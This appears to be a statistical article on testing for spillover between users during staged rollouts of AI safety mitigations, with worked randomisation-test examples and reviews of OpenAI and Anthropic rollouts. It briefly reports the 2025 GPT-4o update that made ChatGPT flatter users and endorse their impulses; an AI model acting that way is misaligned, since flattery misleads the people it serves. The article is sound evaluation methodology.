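# Testing for spillover between users during the staged rollout of an AI safety mitigation

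## Staged rollouts and spillover between users

A staged rollout releases a change in steps, called stages, to a rising share of users, for example 1%, then 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, before everyone gets it. When an AI company releases a chatbot safety mitigation this way, its engineers can compare users who already have the mitigation (treated users) with those who do not yet have it (control users). That comparison gives a fair estimate of the mitigation's effect only if treating one user does not affect anyone else. Treating one user may often affect others, because people share prompts and projects, and the company trains its next model on their conversations. Statisticians call an effect of one user's treatment on another user's outcome spillover, or interference. They have developed randomisation tests that can detect it without a correct model of who affects whom.

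### What companies release, and why in stages

A safety mitigation is a change meant to reduce harmful behaviour by an AI system or its users. It may be a classifier (a separate model that scores prompts or replies and blocks the dangerous ones), a router that sends sensitive messages to a stricter model, or an update to the main model itself. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) covers both training models to refuse dangerous requests and adding tools to the finished product that detect harmful outputs.

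Safety mitigations can go wrong in ways that laboratory tests miss. For example, a classifier may block nurses asking about overdoses. Companies therefore gradually increase the share of users who receive a mitigation, to manage risk and monitor performance. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes this practice as standard on large experimentation platforms.

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, then released it to everyone on 24 and 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday the 27th, and the rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. A slower release would have exposed fewer people to the faulty model while the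 evidence came in.

### Which rollouts assign users at random

For the tests to work, the users who got the mitigation first must have been chosen at random. Readers can rarely tell from public accounts of AI safety rollouts whether they were, and "rolling out" can describe almost any way of choosing them.

In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that OpenAI had "started testing a new safety routing system" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said the system could temporarily switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, message by message. He did not say what share of users the test covered, and he did not mention random assignment.

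OpenAI's age prediction followed in January 2026. A model estimates from an account's behaviour whether its owner is under 18. If so, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes the rollout as under way, with the EU to follow some weeks later. The estimated age determines who gets the protections. Age also determines who gets ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections that OpenAI launched in August 2026. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users whose stated or estimated age is under 18 enter it automatically. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an account can move into the teen version when the prediction changes and out again when its owner proves to be an adult.

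Among these accounts, only the one on sycophancy documents random assignment, and it does so indirectly. In it, OpenAI lists small A/B tests as a regular step before it releases a model update. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines an A/B test as a randomised controlled experiment. OpenAI's statement covers model updates in general and does not show that it assigned the router or the teen protections at random.

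### How spillover distorts the comparison

Suppose a company releases a classifier to a random 10% of users and counts harmful completions per 10,000 conversations. Treated users have 4 and control users have 10, a gap of 6. When the company expands the release to 50% of users, treated users still have 4, but control users now have 7. The gap has halved because the control rate fell, but a manager might conclude that the classifier has become less effective.

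The classifier works as well as before. Much of the misuse comes from prompts that users copy from one another, and the classifier blocks all of those. The 4 that get through are prompts people write for themselves. Treated users find that the copied prompts fail and stop passing them on, so control users send fewer harmful requests too. Comparing the two groups therefore understates the classifier's benefit. If the control rate falls in a straight line as the share of treated users rises, it was 10.75 before the release. Full release would bring the rate down to 4, a fall of 6.75, which is more than twice the gap between the groups at 50%.

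Spillover can also make the gap between treated and control accounts overstate the effect of full release. Suppose that every account starts with a harm rate of 10, and that people whose requests the classifier blocks repeat them from an untreated account. At 50% treated, the rate is 4 in the treated accounts and 16 in the control accounts. The gap is 12, but the service as a whole produces as much harm as before. At full release, no untreated accounts remain, so the rate falls by 6, which is half the gap.

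| Invented case | Share treated | Treated users | Control users | Gap | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer harmful prompts circulate | 10% | 4 | 10 | 6 | 9.4 |
| Fewer harmful prompts circulate | 50% | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Misuse moves to untreated accounts | 10% | 4 | 10.7 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Misuse moves to untreated accounts | 50% | 4 | 16 | 12 | 10 |

Both patterns have counterparts in other fields. *Assessment of Vaccine Herd Protection* describes a cholera vaccine trial in Matlab, Bangladesh, in which researchers compared placebo recipients in neighbourhoods with different levels of vaccination. Placebo recipients had 7 cases of cholera per 1,000 where coverage was lowest and 1.5 per 1,000 where it was highest. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the well-covered neighbourhoods would have made the vaccine look much less useful than it was.

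Ride-hailing has a problem similar to the second case. Kim, Byun and Jang (2026) point out in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* that bonuses for drivers in selected zones can draw drivers away from neighbouring zones. (Their "guardrail" is a limit on how much service a group of zones may lose, not an AI safeguard.) A platform that compared zones with and without bonuses would count the displaced drivers twice, once as a gain in the zones with bonuses and once as a loss in the zones without them.

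There seems to be no published test for spillover in the rollout of an AI safety mitigation. The methods and evidence come from social networks, online marketplaces, recommender systems and field experiments in economics. Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, developed ways to contain spillover in experiments on social sharing at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Writing on chatbots has mostly just noted the problem. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, analyses A/B tests of language models on the assumption that different users' conversations are independent. Li acknowledges in a footnote that this assumption fails if users learn from each other, or if the model's replies to one user depend on its earlier conversations with others. The size of such effects in a safety rollout is unknown.

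### The no-spillover hypothesis

A shrinking gap does not prove spillover, since chance or a change in the news could also shrink it. Testing for spillover first requires stating precisely what its absence would mean, usually in terms of potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the outcome a user would have under a given assignment of all users. Only one assignment happens, so we never observe the outcomes under the others, but each has a definite value, and a hypothesis about it can be true or false.

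With $n$ users and a single stage, there are $2^n$ ways to assign the mitigation, so each user has $2^n$ potential outcomes, as *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) notes. With 20 users, each has more than a million. Ordinary A/B analysis reduces this to two, one with the mitigation and one without, by assuming that a user's outcome doesn't depend on other users' assignments. This is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA).

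A staged rollout adds a time dimension. Write $W_{i,k}=1$ if user $i$ has the mitigation at stage $k$ and $W_{i,k}=0$ otherwise, and let $\pi_k$ be the share treated at that stage. Under nested assignment, a user who has received the mitigation keeps it at every later stage. Han and colleagues formalise this as follows. At the first stage each user gets the mitigation with probability $\pi_1$. At each later stage, a user who already has it keeps it, and a user who does not gets it with probability

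$$\frac{\pi_k-\pi_{k-1}}{1-\pi_{k-1}}.$$

To go from 10% to 25%, for example, the company randomly draws one in six of the remaining control users for treatment, since 0.15/0.90 is about 0.167. Each stage on its own is then an ordinary randomised experiment with share $\pi_k$. Across the stages, each user has an assignment history, such as control, control, treated, treated, treated. With five stages there are six possible histories, because a user can enter treatment at any stage or not at all.

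Now let $w$ stand for a complete table of assignments, with a row for every user and a column for every stage, and let $Y_{i,k}(w)$ be user $i$'s outcome at stage $k$ under that table. The no-spillover hypothesis is

$$Y_{i,k}(w)=Y_{i,k}(\tilde w)\quad\text{whenever } w_i=\tilde w_i,$$

for every user $i$ and every stage $k$, where $w_i$ is the user's own row. In words, each user's outcomes depend only on that user's own assignment history. Change everybody else's row in any way at all, and the user's harmful completions stay the same.

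The hypothesis allows the mitigation to have any effect on the users who have it, including a large effect on some and none on others, and it allows outcomes to drift from stage to stage. It rules out influence from other people's assignments by any route. Bhadra and Schweinberger distinguish direct influence from contagion, in which a treated person's changed behaviour affects someone else. Contagion would also make the hypothesis false, for example if a treated user stopped sharing harmful prompts with others because the prompts no longer worked.

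### Fisher's randomisation test

The statistician Ronald Fisher is usually credited with introducing, in 1935, the standard tool for testing a hypothesis about potential outcomes without modelling the data. It tests the hypothesis that the treatment has no effect of any kind on anyone.

In an invented example, a company randomly picks four of eight users to receive a mitigation. The treated users then have 0, 1, 1 and 2 harmful completions, and the control users have 3, 4, 4 and 6, so the control average is 3.25 higher. If the mitigation does nothing, each user would have had the same count in either group. We can therefore recompute the difference for all 70 ways of choosing four users from eight. Only the actual assignment gives a difference as large as 3.25, so the p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. Because this is below 0.05, a test at the usual 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the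 mitigation does nothing. Such a test rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

With millions of users, there are too many possible assignments to list, so analysts draw a large random sample of assignments using the original assignment rule. *Exact P-values for Network Interference* (Athey, Eckles and Imbens, 2015) gives an upper bound of $1/(4B)$ on the variance of a p-value estimated from $B$ draws. With ten thousand draws, the standard error is at most 0.005.

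The calculation doesn't require a normal distribution or a large sample, but it does require that the randomisation actually took place. *What is a randomization test?* (Zhang and Zhao, 2022) illustrates this by reanalysing an Australian trial with the same nested structure as a staged rollout. Six hospital wards lost their weekend physiotherapy and similar services in random order, one ward a month, and the reanalysis tested whether patients then stayed longer. Shuffling the order of the wards, the one thing the trial had randomised, gave a p-value of 0.083 for the simple difference in average log length of stay. Shuffling the months in which patients arrived gave 0.0000 to four decimal places. But patients were not randomly assigned to months, and seasonal illness alone could make the months differ, so the second p-value depends on an assumption that may well be false.

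The same objection applies to a rollout by estimated age. Accounts with teen protections differ from the rest because their owners are mostly younger, and shuffling the labels between the two groups treats the protections as if they had been assigned at random, when they were assigned by estimated age.

### Why the no-spillover hypothesis needs a different test

Fisher's test works because his hypothesis is sharp, meaning that the hypothesis and the observed data together determine every potential outcome the test needs. Under his hypothesis that the mitigation has no effect on anyone, a user with 3 harmful completions would have had 3 under every possible assignment.

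The no-spillover hypothesis does not permit this. Under the hypothesis, a control user with 3 harmful completions would still have 3 in any redraw that leaves them in the control group, whatever happens to other users. In a redraw that gives them the mitigation, the count could be 3, 1 or 0, because the hypothesis allows the mitigation to affect the user who receives it, and we have no data on how this user behaves with it. We then can't compute the difference between groups.

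The gaps are common. If assignments in a single stage at 50% were redrawn independently, about half of all users would switch to the state in which they were not observed. Over the five stages from 1% to 50%, only about 34% of users would draw the same assignment history again.

One could close the gaps by also assuming that the mitigation has no effect on its own user. Yanagi (2026) observes in *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* that the two assumptions together are exactly Fisher's hypothesis. But a classifier that blocks harmful completions for the people who have it makes this combined hypothesis false even without spillover, so rejecting it would not show whether spillover exists.

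Zhang and Zhao call hypotheses of this kind "partially sharp" because they determine the outcomes under some assignments but not others. The test therefore uses only the assignments under which the outcomes are known. The analyst picks some users, called focal users, holds their assignments fixed, and redraws which of the other users receive the mitigation.

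## Choosing the unit, the outcome and the suspected exposure

Before the first stage, the company has to decide what to assign at random, what to measure, and how it suspects one user's treatment affects other users. It should put them in writing, because the test keeps its 5% error rate only if nobody picks the measurements after seeing which ones give a small p-value. An analyst who tries ten unrelated outcomes when there is no spillover has a 40% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05.

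*Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation*, a guide from Microsoft's A/B testing team, likewise starts with the hypothesis and the metrics that could refute it. The plan should also cover how to treat days when something breaks. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a trial of a monitor for an AI agent that had rules for such days before anyone read the data, and those rules applied when the host computer shut down for a day.

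### The unit

A company could assign a mitigation by message, conversation, account, person or workspace. A workspace is a group of accounts, such as a business customer's, that shares settings, projects or conversations.

Small units are attractive because there are more of them. *Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference* (2021) compares two designs that Facebook used to test video playback. In one, Facebook gave all of a user's videos the same treatment, and in the other it assigned a treatment separately for each video a user saw. Standard errors for the number of times videos stalled were about three times larger when Facebook assigned whole users. But the two designs also gave systematically different estimates, as one would expect if treating one video affected the same user's other videos.

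Messages in a chatbot have the same problem, since each reply becomes part of the context for the next. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that when a classifier stops certain requests, Claude by default answers with a less capable model, and the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. One treated message can therefore change every control message after it. *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square* (2017) defends assigning treatment separately for each post and viewer by arguing that a viewer would rarely see two test posts in a row. That is reasonable when 1% of messages are treated, but at 50%, about half of all messages would follow a treated one.

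Assigning whole conversations contains this carry-over. It also gives everyone in a shared conversation the same treatment, which can change the result. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) discusses hiding the comment box under stories in Facebook's News Feed, either for all viewers of a story or separately for each viewer, and attributes differences in results between such designs to spillover. But one conversation can still affect the next. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), ChatGPT has been able since May 2026 to use "safety summaries", short notes on warning signs in a user's earlier conversations.

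For a consumer chatbot, the account is usually the best unit because it keeps each person's experience consistent and lets the company measure whether people come back. *Choosing a Randomization Unit* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) makes the general point that the unit affects both the user's experience and the metrics available. People who are not logged in are harder to assign because the company may have only a browser cookie to identify them. Microsoft warns that someone who clears their cookies can be assigned to the other group on the next visit.

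A company can assign a mitigation by account even if it acts on single messages, as ChatGPT's safety router does. OpenAI could turn the router on for a random set of accounts and keep the rest as controls. The router would check every message in the treated accounts and switch a few to another model. Users in those accounts would count as treated even if they never wrote anything sensitive, because the treatment is having the router on. Comparing switched messages with unswitched ones wouldn't isolate the router's effect, because the switched messages are the sensitive ones.

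When people hold several accounts, the person would be a better unit than the account, but the company often can't tell which accounts belong to the same person. The choice of unit also changes what counts as spillover. If someone is blocked on one account and repeats the request from another, that is spillover if the unit is the account, but part of a single response to the mitigation if the unit is the person.

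Business customers may require assignment by workspace, because they expect everyone in it to have the same features. This leaves fewer units, which makes small effects harder to detect. Microsoft's *Why Tenant-Randomized A/B Test is Challenging and Tenant-Pairing May Not Work* gives the example of 500,000 users in organisations of 100, which provide only 5,000 units. In Microsoft's own products, the smallest effect a test could detect was at least ten times as large when it assigned organisations as when it assigned users. Some users also belong to more than one organisation, so spillover can still occur between units.

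No unit smaller than the whole service is certain to be free of spillover. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014), a study of Google's advertising, found signs that browsers running in parallel affected one another's ads. Treating all of Google as the unit would remove this spillover but reduce the sample size to one.

The test has to re-randomise whatever unit the rollout randomised. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) notes that the unit a company analyses may differ from the unit it randomises. A company that assigns accounts can analyse conversations individually, but the test must reassign all of an account's conversations together. Shuffling them separately would repeat the mistake of shuffling patients' arrival months when the trial had randomised the order of the wards.

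### The outcome

The most relevant outcome is usually the number of harmful completions, as judged by people or a model reading a random sample of conversations. The judges should not know which group a conversation comes from, so the company has to remove any notices that a classifier intervened. Automated judges also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that during a public challenge to break its classifiers, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one of the eight questions. If a grader tends to refuse the most harmful material, it will undercount harm most in the group that has the most of it.

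Classifier flags are much cheaper and cover every conversation, but harm is rare, so most flags may be false alarms. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after it replies. It catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose spillover cuts the number of harmful conversations among control users from 10 to 7 per 10,000. A scorer with those error rates would produce about 108 flags per 10,000 conversations before and 105 after, so a 30% fall in harmful conversations would reduce flags by only about 2%. Flags are more useful for finding conversations to judge. The company can judge all the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results to account for the sampling.

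Refusals of harmless requests show how much the mitigation hinders legitimate use, though someone has to judge which refused requests were harmless. These refusals can also cause spillover, for instance when a nurse whose question the classifier blocks asks a colleague in the control group to try.

The company records return visits in the same way for every user, and nobody has to grade them. But they are hard to interpret, because a user who leaves may be a nurse who got tired of refusals or someone who wanted help with a crime. The users who first tried OpenAI's sycophantic update seemed to like it, so a high return rate doesn't show that a change is safe.

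A sensible plan uses the number of completions judged harmful per account, over a fixed number of days, as the main outcome and lists the other outcomes as secondary. A rate per conversation can mislead because if refusals drive away people with harmless questions, the rate rises even when the amount of harm stays the same.

### Scoring control users silently

When the mitigation is itself a classifier, a company can easily make the mistake of running it and logging its flags only for treated users' traffic. The company then has no count for control users to compare with the treated users' count. User reports and older filters can't supply a comparable count, because they catch different things.

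The remedy is to run the classifier on control traffic too, recording its scores without acting on them. Engineers call this a shadow deployment. Microsoft describes a similar method, counterfactual logging, which it used to test a new weather box in its search engine, Bing. For each control search, Bing recorded whether the box would have appeared. Analysts could then compare users who saw the box with control users who would have seen it.

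The scoring classifier and its threshold must stay fixed for the whole rollout. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic retrained the biology classifier used with its Claude Fable 5 model in August 2026, and that in the company's tests this cut the biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. If a similar update fell between two stages, a company that measured harm with its live classifier would see a large apparent improvement even if users' behavior hadn't changed. The company can still update the classifier that blocks requests if it has to, as long as it keeps the old version running for measurement and records the update as a change to the treatment.

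For the same reason, the scorer should not depend on which model replied. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the model that held the conversation also assesses it. This works well for finding misuse, but in a test of a router or a new model, different models would score the treated and control users.

Some flag counts aren't comparable between treated and control users even when the scorer is frozen. A treated user whose request fails may rephrase it five times and collect six flags, while a control user gets an answer the first time and collects one. Counting at most one flag per conversation reduces the problem. The scoring must not slow down control users' replies. The plan should also specify what staff will do when the scoring turns up something dangerous, because if they suspend control accounts over silent scores, those accounts are no longer untreated.

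A silent phase before the first stage is a good time to find faults in the classifier. On its first production run, the monitor in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* raised false alarms about a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately repeated. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without raising another alarm.

### Silent scoring at Anthropic

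*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented case on a large chatbot, Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that needs little compute checks the model's internal activations in every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to determine whether to block. Anthropic ran it as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

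The paper compares this with 0.38% for the earlier system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the difference as an 87% drop.

| | Earlier system: 0.38% | Newer system: 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Rise in refusals over the same model without classifiers | Share of all queries flagged |
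| Traffic | 5,000 sampled conversations | One month of production queries |
| Blocked subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Model protected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

In a sample of 5,000 conversations, 0.38% is 19 conversations, and Anthropic said at the time that the increase was not statistically significant. The 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for their own version of the older design is a fairer comparison, and it makes the drop about a third. Two intermediate versions had lower rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. These systems protected different models, so even the fairer comparison is rough.

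The 0.05% is also not quite a false-positive rate, because the paper defines it as the proportion of all queries refused, which would include any that deserved refusal. Anthropic's summary describes it as refusals of harmless queries. The paper's main text describes a month of shadow deployment, but according to a caption in its appendix, the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment.

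The rate also depends on the denominator. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no switch to a weaker model. The remaining sessions, fewer than 5%, can't be compared directly with the 0.05% figure because a session contains many requests. If one request in a thousand triggered a switch, independently of the others, about 5% of 50-request sessions would contain at least one switch.

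Anthropic's silent scoring had no treated and control groups, so it provides no evidence about spillover, but it shows that a company can silently score a major chatbot's traffic for a month.

### The suspected exposure

The last choice is a guess about how other people's treatment reaches a user. Han and colleagues call this the candidate exposure and write it as

$$H_{i,k}=h_i(W_{-i,k}),$$

where $W_{-i,k}$ lists everyone's assignments at stage $k$ except user $i$'s, and the function $h_i$ turns that list into one or more numbers. For example, suppose a user shared conversations with four people in the month before the rollout. If one of them has the mitigation at the 10% stage and two have it at the 25% stage, the user's exposure rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The company could instead use the number of treated contacts, or include contacts of contacts.

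A wrong guess about the exposure lowers the test's power but doesn't make it invalid. Without spillover, no formula based on other people's assignments can predict a user's outcomes except by chance. If there is spillover but the formula measures the wrong exposure, the test will probably miss it. The company should, however, use a list of contacts from before the first stage. The mitigation may change who shares with whom, and the redraws would then use a network that the real assignment had helped to shape.

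| Channel | Candidate exposure | Does it differ between users? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared conversation | Share of the user's earlier conversation partners who are treated | Yes |
| Shared workspace | Share of the other accounts in the workspace that are treated | Between workspaces, but hardly within one |
| Requests passed between users | Share treated among accounts that sent near-identical requests before the rollout | Yes |
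| Several accounts held by one person | Whether another account with the same payment method or device is treated | Yes, though it is zero for most users |
| Retraining on pooled logs | Share of the training conversations that come from treated users | No, if everyone gets the same model |
| Shared computing capacity | Share of the traffic on the user's servers that comes from treated users | Only between separate groups of servers |

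A company that suspects several channels can test them together. Han and colleagues suggest computing the test statistic for each network of contacts, adding the results, and comparing the total with its value under each redraw. This gives a single p-value, so the company doesn't need to correct for testing several guesses.

Spillover through retraining or shared computing capacity is harder to test. Microsoft warns that when treated and control users share parts of a machine-learning model, an update to those parts changes both groups' experience. Anthropic uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow its classifiers, so complaints from treated users could change what the classifier later blocks for everyone. If a blocked request runs again on a second model, it takes up computing power that other users may be waiting for. In both cases, changing which users are treated while treating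 the same share of them barely changes anyone's exposure, and any change affects everyone at once. A test within a single stage therefore can't compare users who are more exposed with users who are less exposed, however large the spillover is.

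## Testing for spillover within a single stage

When a stage ends, the company knows which accounts had the mitigation and how many harmful completions each produced. To test for spillover, the analyst looks only at the outcomes of some users, called focal users, and repeatedly redraws which of the other users, called auxiliary users, have the mitigation. If there is no spillover, the actual assignment should fit the focal users' outcomes no better than the redrawn assignments do, except by chance.

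*A General Method for Detecting Interference Between Units in Randomized Experiments* (Aronow, 2012) introduced this conditional randomisation test. Aronow applied it to a mailing experiment before a US primary election and found that whether people voted depended on who else had received the mailings. Athey and colleagues extended the method to other hypotheses about networks, for example that spillover reaches a user from direct contacts but not from contacts of contacts.

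### The procedure

1. Choose the focal users without looking at anyone's assignment or outcome.
2. Work out each focal user's candidate exposure under the actual assignment, and compute a statistic that links exposure to outcomes. A simple one is the average number of harmful completions among focal users with no treated contact, minus the average among those with at least one.
3. Redraw the auxiliary users' assignments by the rule the company used, leaving the focal users' assignments and outcomes alone.
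4. Recompute the exposures and the statistic.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and count the redraws whose statistic is at least as extreme as the actual one.

With $B$ redraws, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of redraws at least as extreme}}{B+1}.$$

The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the actual assignment as one of the draws. Without it, the p-value could be zero, which would overstate the evidence. Ties count as extreme, as they do in Zhang and Zhao's proof that conditional randomisation tests are valid. Ties will be common here because most accounts have few or no harmful completions.

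The redraws have to follow the original assignment rule. If each account independently had a 10% chance of getting the mitigation, each auxiliary account has a 10% chance in every redraw. If the company treated exactly 1,000 accounts and 300 of those are focal, every redraw treats 700 auxiliary accounts. To combine several stages, Han and colleagues permute whole assignment histories, as a later section explains.

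### An example with eight pairs

Suppose a company keeps eight focal accounts out of a stage. Each shares conversations with one other account, and the company randomly chooses four of these eight linked accounts to receive the mitigation. The focal accounts then produce the following numbers of harmful completions.

| Linked account | Harmful completions in the four focal accounts | Mean |
|---|---|---|
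| Treated | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Untreated | 2, 3, 2, 4 | 2.75 |

The difference in means is 2.25. If there is no spillover, the focal accounts would have had the same eight counts whichever linked accounts got the mitigation. We can therefore recompute the difference for all 70 ways of choosing four linked accounts from eight. The eight counts add up to 13. If the focal accounts with treated links have $S$ harmful completions between them, the difference is

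$$\frac{13-S}{4}-\frac{S}{4}=\frac{13-2S}{4}.$$

This is at least 2.25 in either direction only if $S$ is 2 or less, or 11 or more. Only the actual assignment, which selects the counts 0, 0, 1 and 1, gives an $S$ that low, and only the opposite assignment, which selects 2, 2, 3 and 4, gives one that high. So 2 of the 70 assignments are as extreme as the actual one, and the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. The company rejects the no-spillover hypothesis at the 5% level.

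The list of 70 already includes the actual assignment, so the analyst doesn't need to add 1. If the analyst sampled assignments instead, about 286 of 9,999 random redraws would be as extreme as the actual one, again giving a p-value of about 0.029.

The calculation counts both directions because spillover can lower or raise harm among untreated accounts. A company that had committed in advance to test only for a decrease in harm would count one assignment and get a p-value of 0.014.

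Eight pairs are so few that the company can reject the hypothesis only if the two groups of counts do not overlap. The next largest difference is 1.75, and 10 of the 70 assignments give a difference at least that big, so its p-value would be 0.14.

Rejection means that at least one account's outcome depended on someone else's assignment. It doesn't show that spillover changes the average outcome. Bhadra and Schweinberger note that these tests will often reject even when some users' gains from spillover cancel out others' losses.

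### Why the p-value is valid even if the exposure is wrong

The no-spillover hypothesis is sharp here because every redraw holds the focal users' assignments fixed, so under the hypothesis their outcomes don't change either. The statistic uses only focal users' outcomes, so the analyst can compute it for every redraw.

Athey and colleagues describe this as analysing an artificial experiment. We can imagine the company first drew the focal users' assignments, then drew the auxiliary users' assignments given the first draw. The test holds the first draw fixed and uses only the randomness in the second. This discards some information, but the second draw was a real randomised experiment.

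Given the focal users' assignments, the actual auxiliary assignment and the $B$ redraws are $B+1$ independent draws from the same distribution. Under the no-spillover hypothesis, the focal users' outcomes would be the same under all of them, so the actual assignment is no more likely than any redraw to give one of the largest statistics. With 999 redraws, the p-value is 0.05 or less only when the actual assignment's statistic is among the 50 largest of the 1,000, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

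This argument doesn't depend on contacts, workspaces or any other route for spillover. The candidate exposure is used only in the formula for the statistic, and the analyst applies the same formula to every draw. Suppose the company's contact list wrongly links the eight focal accounts to eight strangers who have no influence on them. Complete separation would occur in 2 of 70 assignments, so the test would reject 2.9% of the time, which is below the 5% limit. But it would reject no more often even if the accounts' real contacts affected them strongly.

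The redraws also account for differences in how many contacts users have. Random assignment of the mitigation doesn't make contact with treated users random, as Aronow pointed out in the working-paper version of the 2012 article. At the 10% stage, a user with one contact has a 10% chance of having a treated contact, while a user with ten contacts has a 65% chance of having at least one. If users with more contacts also send more harmful prompts, users with treated contacts will send more of them on average even without spillover. In an ordinary t-test, this difference could look like spillover. In the randomisation test, users with more contacts are also more exposed in nearly every redraw, so the redrawn statistics contain the same imbalance.

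Holding the focal assignments fixed is essential. Bond and colleagues (2012), who studied how messages about voting affected Facebook users and their friends, calculated their p-values as if the messages had no effect on the recipients themselves. Athey and colleagues show that when the treatment does affect its recipients, a test of this kind at the 5% level can reject a true no-spillover hypothesis as often as 20% of the time. A company that made the same assumption about a working classifier could easily detect spillover that doesn't exist.

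### Choosing the focal users and the statistic

An analyst can choose focal users based on anything the rollout could not have changed, such as the contact list or an account's behaviour before the first stage. The choice can't depend on assignments, or on outcomes, which the assignments may have influenced. For example, dropping focal users with treated contacts and high counts would create the appearance of spillover. But a company could limit the focal users to accounts with at least one harmful completion during the silent phase before the rollout, since most other accounts will probably stay at zero whatever happens.

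Any choice that follows this rule gives a valid test, but some choices give much more power than others. Athey and colleagues recommend having many focal users, many auxiliary users and many links between the two groups. In a population of linked pairs, the best choice is to make exactly one account in each pair focal. A pair adds nothing to the test if both accounts are focal, because neither assignment can vary, or if neither is focal, because the test uses only focal users' outcomes. Making a random half of all accounts focal would therefore waste about half of the pairs.

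Real contact networks are messier, and Athey and colleagues suggest two procedures for them. The first picks a random user as focal, makes all of that user's contacts auxiliary, and repeats this with the users who remain. No two focal users are then in direct contact. The second starts with everyone auxiliary and moves users into the focal group one at a time. At each step it picks the user with the largest value of

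$$\frac{K_A-K_F}{K},$$

where $K$ is the user's number of contacts, $K_A$ is how many of them are auxiliary and $K_F$ is how many are focal. It stops when no remaining user has more auxiliary than focal contacts. This usually allows more focal users than the first procedure.

The statistic also affects power. In the example, all the focal accounts were untreated. In a rollout at 50%, about half of the focal users will have the mitigation, and its direct effect on them will add noise to a simple difference in means. Athey and colleagues remove much of this noise by comparing each focal user with others who had the same assignment. Their statistic is

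$$T=\operatorname{Cov}\left(Y_i-\bar Y_{W_i},\;H_i\right),$$

where $Y_i$ is focal user $i$'s outcome, $\bar Y_{W_i}$ is the average outcome of focal users with the same assignment as $i$, and $H_i$ is the share of $i$'s contacts who are treated. The covariance runs over focal users who have at least one contact. Athey and colleagues derived the formula from a linear model in which outcomes change in proportion to the share of treated contacts. If the model is right, this is an efficient way to detect spillover in large samples. If it is wrong, the test is still valid.

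Two other statistics omit this adjustment. One is the average outcome over all links from a focal user to a treated auxiliary user, minus the average over links to untreated ones, so a focal user with ten contacts counts ten times. The other is the correlation between a focal user's outcome and having at least one treated auxiliary contact. It would suit a channel in which one treated contact is enough to affect a user, but it stops being useful at later stages, when almost everyone has a treated contact.

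### Choosing focal users after the assignment

Athey and colleagues' ban on looking at assignments when choosing focal users is stricter than necessary. *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units* (Basse, Feller and Toulis, 2018) shows that the choice can depend on the assignment, provided that the redraws account for this dependence.

Basse and colleagues reanalysed a trial in Philadelphia of a programme to reduce students' absences from school. The trial randomly selected some households for treatment and then randomly treated one student in each. To find out whether the programme also affected the other students in those households, Basse and colleagues compared untreated students in treated households with students in control households. They waited for the assignment before picking one untreated focal student at random from each household, because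 some students picked in advance would turn out to be treated and contribute nothing to this comparison. They then shuffled the households' treated and control labels among the focal students. In this trial, their test had about one-third more power than the alternatives.

The correct redraws follow from Bayes' rule. If $C$ is the choice of focal users and of the assignments to compare, and $W$ is an assignment, the analyst must draw from

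$$P(W\mid C)\;\propto\;P(C\mid W)\,P(W).$$

When the choice does not depend on the assignment, $P(C\mid W)$ is the same for every assignment that the test compares, and the formula reduces to the original assignment rule. Otherwise the formula can give a different distribution from that rule. Suppose a company treats each account with probability one half, then picks one untreated account as the focal account from every pair that has one, choosing at random if both are untreated. Pairs with one treated account are twice as common as pairs with none, so a focal account's partner has the mitigation with probability two-thirds. An analyst who redrew the partners' assignments with probability one half would be using the wrong distribution.

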